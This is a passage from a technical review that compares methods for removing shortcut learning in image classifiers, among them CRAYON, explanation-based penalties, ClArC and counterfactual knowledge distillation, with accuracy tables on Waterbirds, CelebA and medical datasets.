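CRAYON corrects a finished network in two ways, which a developer can combine. The attention version shows people a Grad-CAM map of each training image and asks whether the network is looking in the right place. Let $S_{np}$ be the original map of image *n* at pixel *p*, and $S'_{np}$ the map during further training. *R* contains the images with a "yes" and *I* those with a "no". The program adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

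$$\frac{\alpha}{|R|}\sum_{n\in R}\sum_p S'_{np}(1-S_{np})+\frac{\beta}{|I|}\sum_{n\in I}\sum_p S'_{np}S_{np}$$

The loss penalizes attribution outside the region the network already used after a "yes", and inside that region after a "no". At a pixel where the old map is 0.9 and the new one is 1, the penalty grows by 0.1 after a "yes" and by 0.9 after a "no", before weighting by α and β.

In the pruning version, people answer questions about the network's 2,048 last-layer features instead. For each feature, they see the three image patches that activate it most. The program removes each feature that gets mostly "no" answers, then refits the last layer. On Waterbirds, it removed 1,034 features.

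Lee and colleagues collected answers from 5,893 crowdworkers. For Waterbirds, they asked two workers about each map, "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?", and used the map only if both gave the same answer. One worker judged each patch. The second dataset was a version of CelebA in which the task is to recognise a smile and hair colour is the spurious feature. Of its 20,200 training images, 200 are counterexamples. The third, the Backgrounds Challenge, has nine broad ImageNet classes and a test set with randomly swapped backgrounds. Workers judged maps for only 10% of its training images.

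Of the twelve methods compared with CRAYON, seven used no annotation and five used masks or boxes. The table shows CRAYON, logit correction (the best method without annotation on Waterbirds), and some of the others.

| Method | Annotation | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | None | 28.4% | 72.1% | 32.6% | 73.7% | 78.3% |
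| CRAYON, attention | Yes or no | 72.3% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 80.9% |
| CRAYON, pruning | Yes or no | 69.0% | 83.1% | 69.5% | 86.8% | 78.6% |
| CRAYON, both | Yes or no | 76.0% | 86.0% | 84.4% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 46.9% | 78.3% | 35.3% | 74.3% | 77.6% |
| Logit correction | None | 61.7% | 80.4% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.8% |
| Gradient penalty | Masks | 54.0% | 82.3% | 42.2% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
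| ActDiff | Masks | 64.6% | 84.5% | 41.3% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Rao and colleagues' guidance | Boxes | 66.4% | 85.9% | 33.3% | 73.0% | 80.8% |

CRAYON beats boxes by 10 points on the worst Waterbirds group but barely beats them on average accuracy. Its much larger lead on CelebA is weak evidence of how it would compare with careful human masks, because Lee and colleagues generated the CelebA masks automatically from the position of the eyes and mouth, and the boxes around them included the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls. The comparison also omits the strongest balancing methods, such as group DRO and last-layer retraining with group labels.

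Judging fewer maps reduced annotation time with little loss of accuracy. With maps for about 500 Waterbirds images, the attention version reached 69.7% worst-group accuracy, and adding pruning raised this to 74.7%. At 4.5 seconds per answer, judging the maps takes 1.3 hours, and judging the 2,060 patches for pruning takes another 2.6 hours.

The "yes" answers contributed most to CRAYON's accuracy. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 67.4% with only the "yes" answers and 46.6% with only the "no" answers. CRAYON therefore depends on a network that already attends to the bird in some images.

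### Six corrections that start from the same marks

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, held the annotation constant, which allows a cleaner comparison of ways to use it. They tested four penalties on attribution to the spurious feature, one method that rewards attribution to relevant areas (HINT), and one that adds altered copies of the images to the training set. They used Decoy-MNIST, its counterpart with pictures of clothing, and the ISIC skin photographs. The table gives overall test accuracy.

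| Method | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy clothing | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Altered copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

Altering the images worked about as well as the best penalties on the two artificial datasets, but it needed many more marked images, whereas the input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen. It was also more sensitive to incomplete marks. When the marks covered only part of the decoy square in Decoy-MNIST, the gain from altering the images fell from 20.0 to 6.7 points, while the input-gradient penalty still gained 19.6.

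No method improved accuracy on ISIC, although the Grad-CAM penalty cut the Grad-CAM score on the coloured patches from 35.2% to 0.9%. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the correction worked, which is too generous because explanation maps often change more than the model's behaviour does. They also did not report accuracy separately for images with and without patches, so the overall figure could hide opposite changes in the two groups.

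They also ran the control that Shrestha and colleagues recommend. With arbitrary marks, CDEP gained 17.8 points on Decoy-MNIST, nearly as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct ones. The input-gradient penalty gained 3.3 points with arbitrary marks and 19.9 with correct ones.

### A benchmark across families

Delzer and Bender ran the broadest recent test on training data with very few counterexamples. They used five datasets, four of them in two versions, for a total of nine. For each of the nine, they trained one ResNet-18 from random weights, then tried to correct that same network with every method. Eight had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group. The ninth, a real collection of ovarian follicle images in which size is the spurious feature, had 93 training images in its smallest group.

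Group DRO and last-layer retraining (DFR) represented balancing. Two other methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, used the same group labels differently. They estimate the direction *v* in which a layer's activations *a* change when the spurious feature is present. P-ClArC removes that component from the activations, while RR-ClArC penalises the output's sensitivity to it:

$$\lambda\,\big(v\cdot\nabla_a f\big)^2$$

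The fifth method was Bender and colleagues' counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which a generator alters images and a teacher checks them. The table shows the published results averaged over the nine versions.

| Method | Supervision | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Group labels | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 71.3% | 48.4% |
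| P-ClArC | Group labels | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Group labels | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Verdicts on generated images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the best average accuracy on six of the nine versions, but it used information that the other methods did not have, because a network trained on balanced data gave the verdicts in place of a person. It needed four verdicts per image, or 4,000 for most datasets, compared with 1,000 group labels. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. On one version of the tissue slides, it left average accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

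DFR was at a disadvantage under these conditions. It normally refits the last layer on held-out images, but here it had to use 32 training images that the network had usually memorised, so there was little error left to learn from. DFR had more to learn from on the follicle images, where its average accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 83.9% for CFKD. DFR also had the best worst-group accuracy there, at 70.8%.

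An earlier test by Bender and colleagues also included generic augmentation, which uses a generator to vary the training images without targeting any weakness of the network. It left accuracy unchanged on three of five datasets and raised it by 4 and 12 points on the other two, where CFKD raised it by 43 and 28. The teacher's knowledge was essential to CFKD, since accuracy fell to chance in a separate test where the teacher's verdicts were random.

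Group labels provide weaker supervision when a program infers them. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by clustering attribution maps, but got usable labels for only five of the nine versions, mostly after sorting the clusters by hand. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average accuracy on the follicle images fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

### The direct comparisons in one table

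Each row compares two methods within one paper. The last two columns give each method's change from standard training in percentage points, with the first method's number first. A dash means no comparable figure is available. Only the two numbers within a cell can be safely compared with each other.

| Paper and data | Counterexamples in training | First method | Second method | Worst group | Average |
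|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Waterbirds | 240 | R4RR, phrases | AFR, no group labels | +15.9 / +19.2 | +3.1 / +4.8 |
| Yang, Waterbirds-100 | None | R4RR, phrases | AFR, no group labels | +44.5 / −1.9 | +18.9 / −0.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, Waterbirds | 240 | CRAYON, yes or no | Guidance, boxes | +47.7 / +38.0 | +14.0 / +13.8 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, decoy clothing | None | Gradient penalty, masks | Altered copies, masks | – | +31.1 / +29.4 |
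| Delzer and Bender, nine versions | Mostly 8 per minority group | CFKD, verdicts | Group DRO, group labels | +41.1 / +26.1 | +19.4 / +6.6 |
| Koebler and colleagues, knees | 2.5% of arthritic knees | LVLM-VA, class descriptions | Subsampling, group labels | +16.1 / +31.6 | +0.7 / −10.1 |
| Koebler and colleagues, skin | 10 | LVLM-VA, class descriptions | Subsampling, group labels | +21.6 / +27.9 | +0.9 / −10.2 |
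| Xuan and colleagues, Waterbirds | 240 | SLIM, 120 judgements | Group DRO, group labels | +26.5 / +27.3 | – |
| Clarify, Waterbirds | 240 | One phrase | Group DRO, group labels | +6.4 / +17.9 | −11.9 / −7.9 |
| Roder and Schweighofer, Waterbirds | None | Swapped backgrounds, 287 rough masks | Next best method, exact outlines | +58.8 / +45.7 | – |

### How the ranking changes with the data

Balancing is hard to outperform when the data contain dozens or hundreds of counterexamples. AFR and group DRO have the highest scores in their rows on ordinary Waterbirds, though SLIM came within a point of group DRO. DFR and CFKD nearly tie on the follicle images, which fits this pattern.

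With about ten counterexamples per group, the choice of remedy depends on whether the developer cares more about the worst group or the average. Subsampling helps the worst group but lowers the average, as the knee and skin rows show. Methods that add new images or penalise a direction in the network did better on both measures in Delzer and Bender's tests. A stronger starting network narrows the gap between methods. When Bender and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a large model already trained on tissue slides, CFKD averaged 75.2% and DFR 73.6%, compared with 78.7% and 71.9% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

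Guidance and altered images perform best when the training data contains no counterexamples to the spurious correlation. The two Waterbirds-100 results above are the clearest evidence, and Bender and colleagues found that CFKD also still worked when the minority groups were empty.

These rankings depend on a mask being able to separate the spurious feature from the core one, and Friedrich and colleagues chose their datasets for this property. When a mask can't do this, as with stain colour or gender, methods that act on the network's internal features or change the whole image do better. On one version of the tissue slides, RR-ClArC raised average accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3%, compared with 72.6% for group DRO. On one version of the blond-hair task, with gender as the spurious feature, CFKD raised average accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2%, while no other method gained more than 2.4 points.
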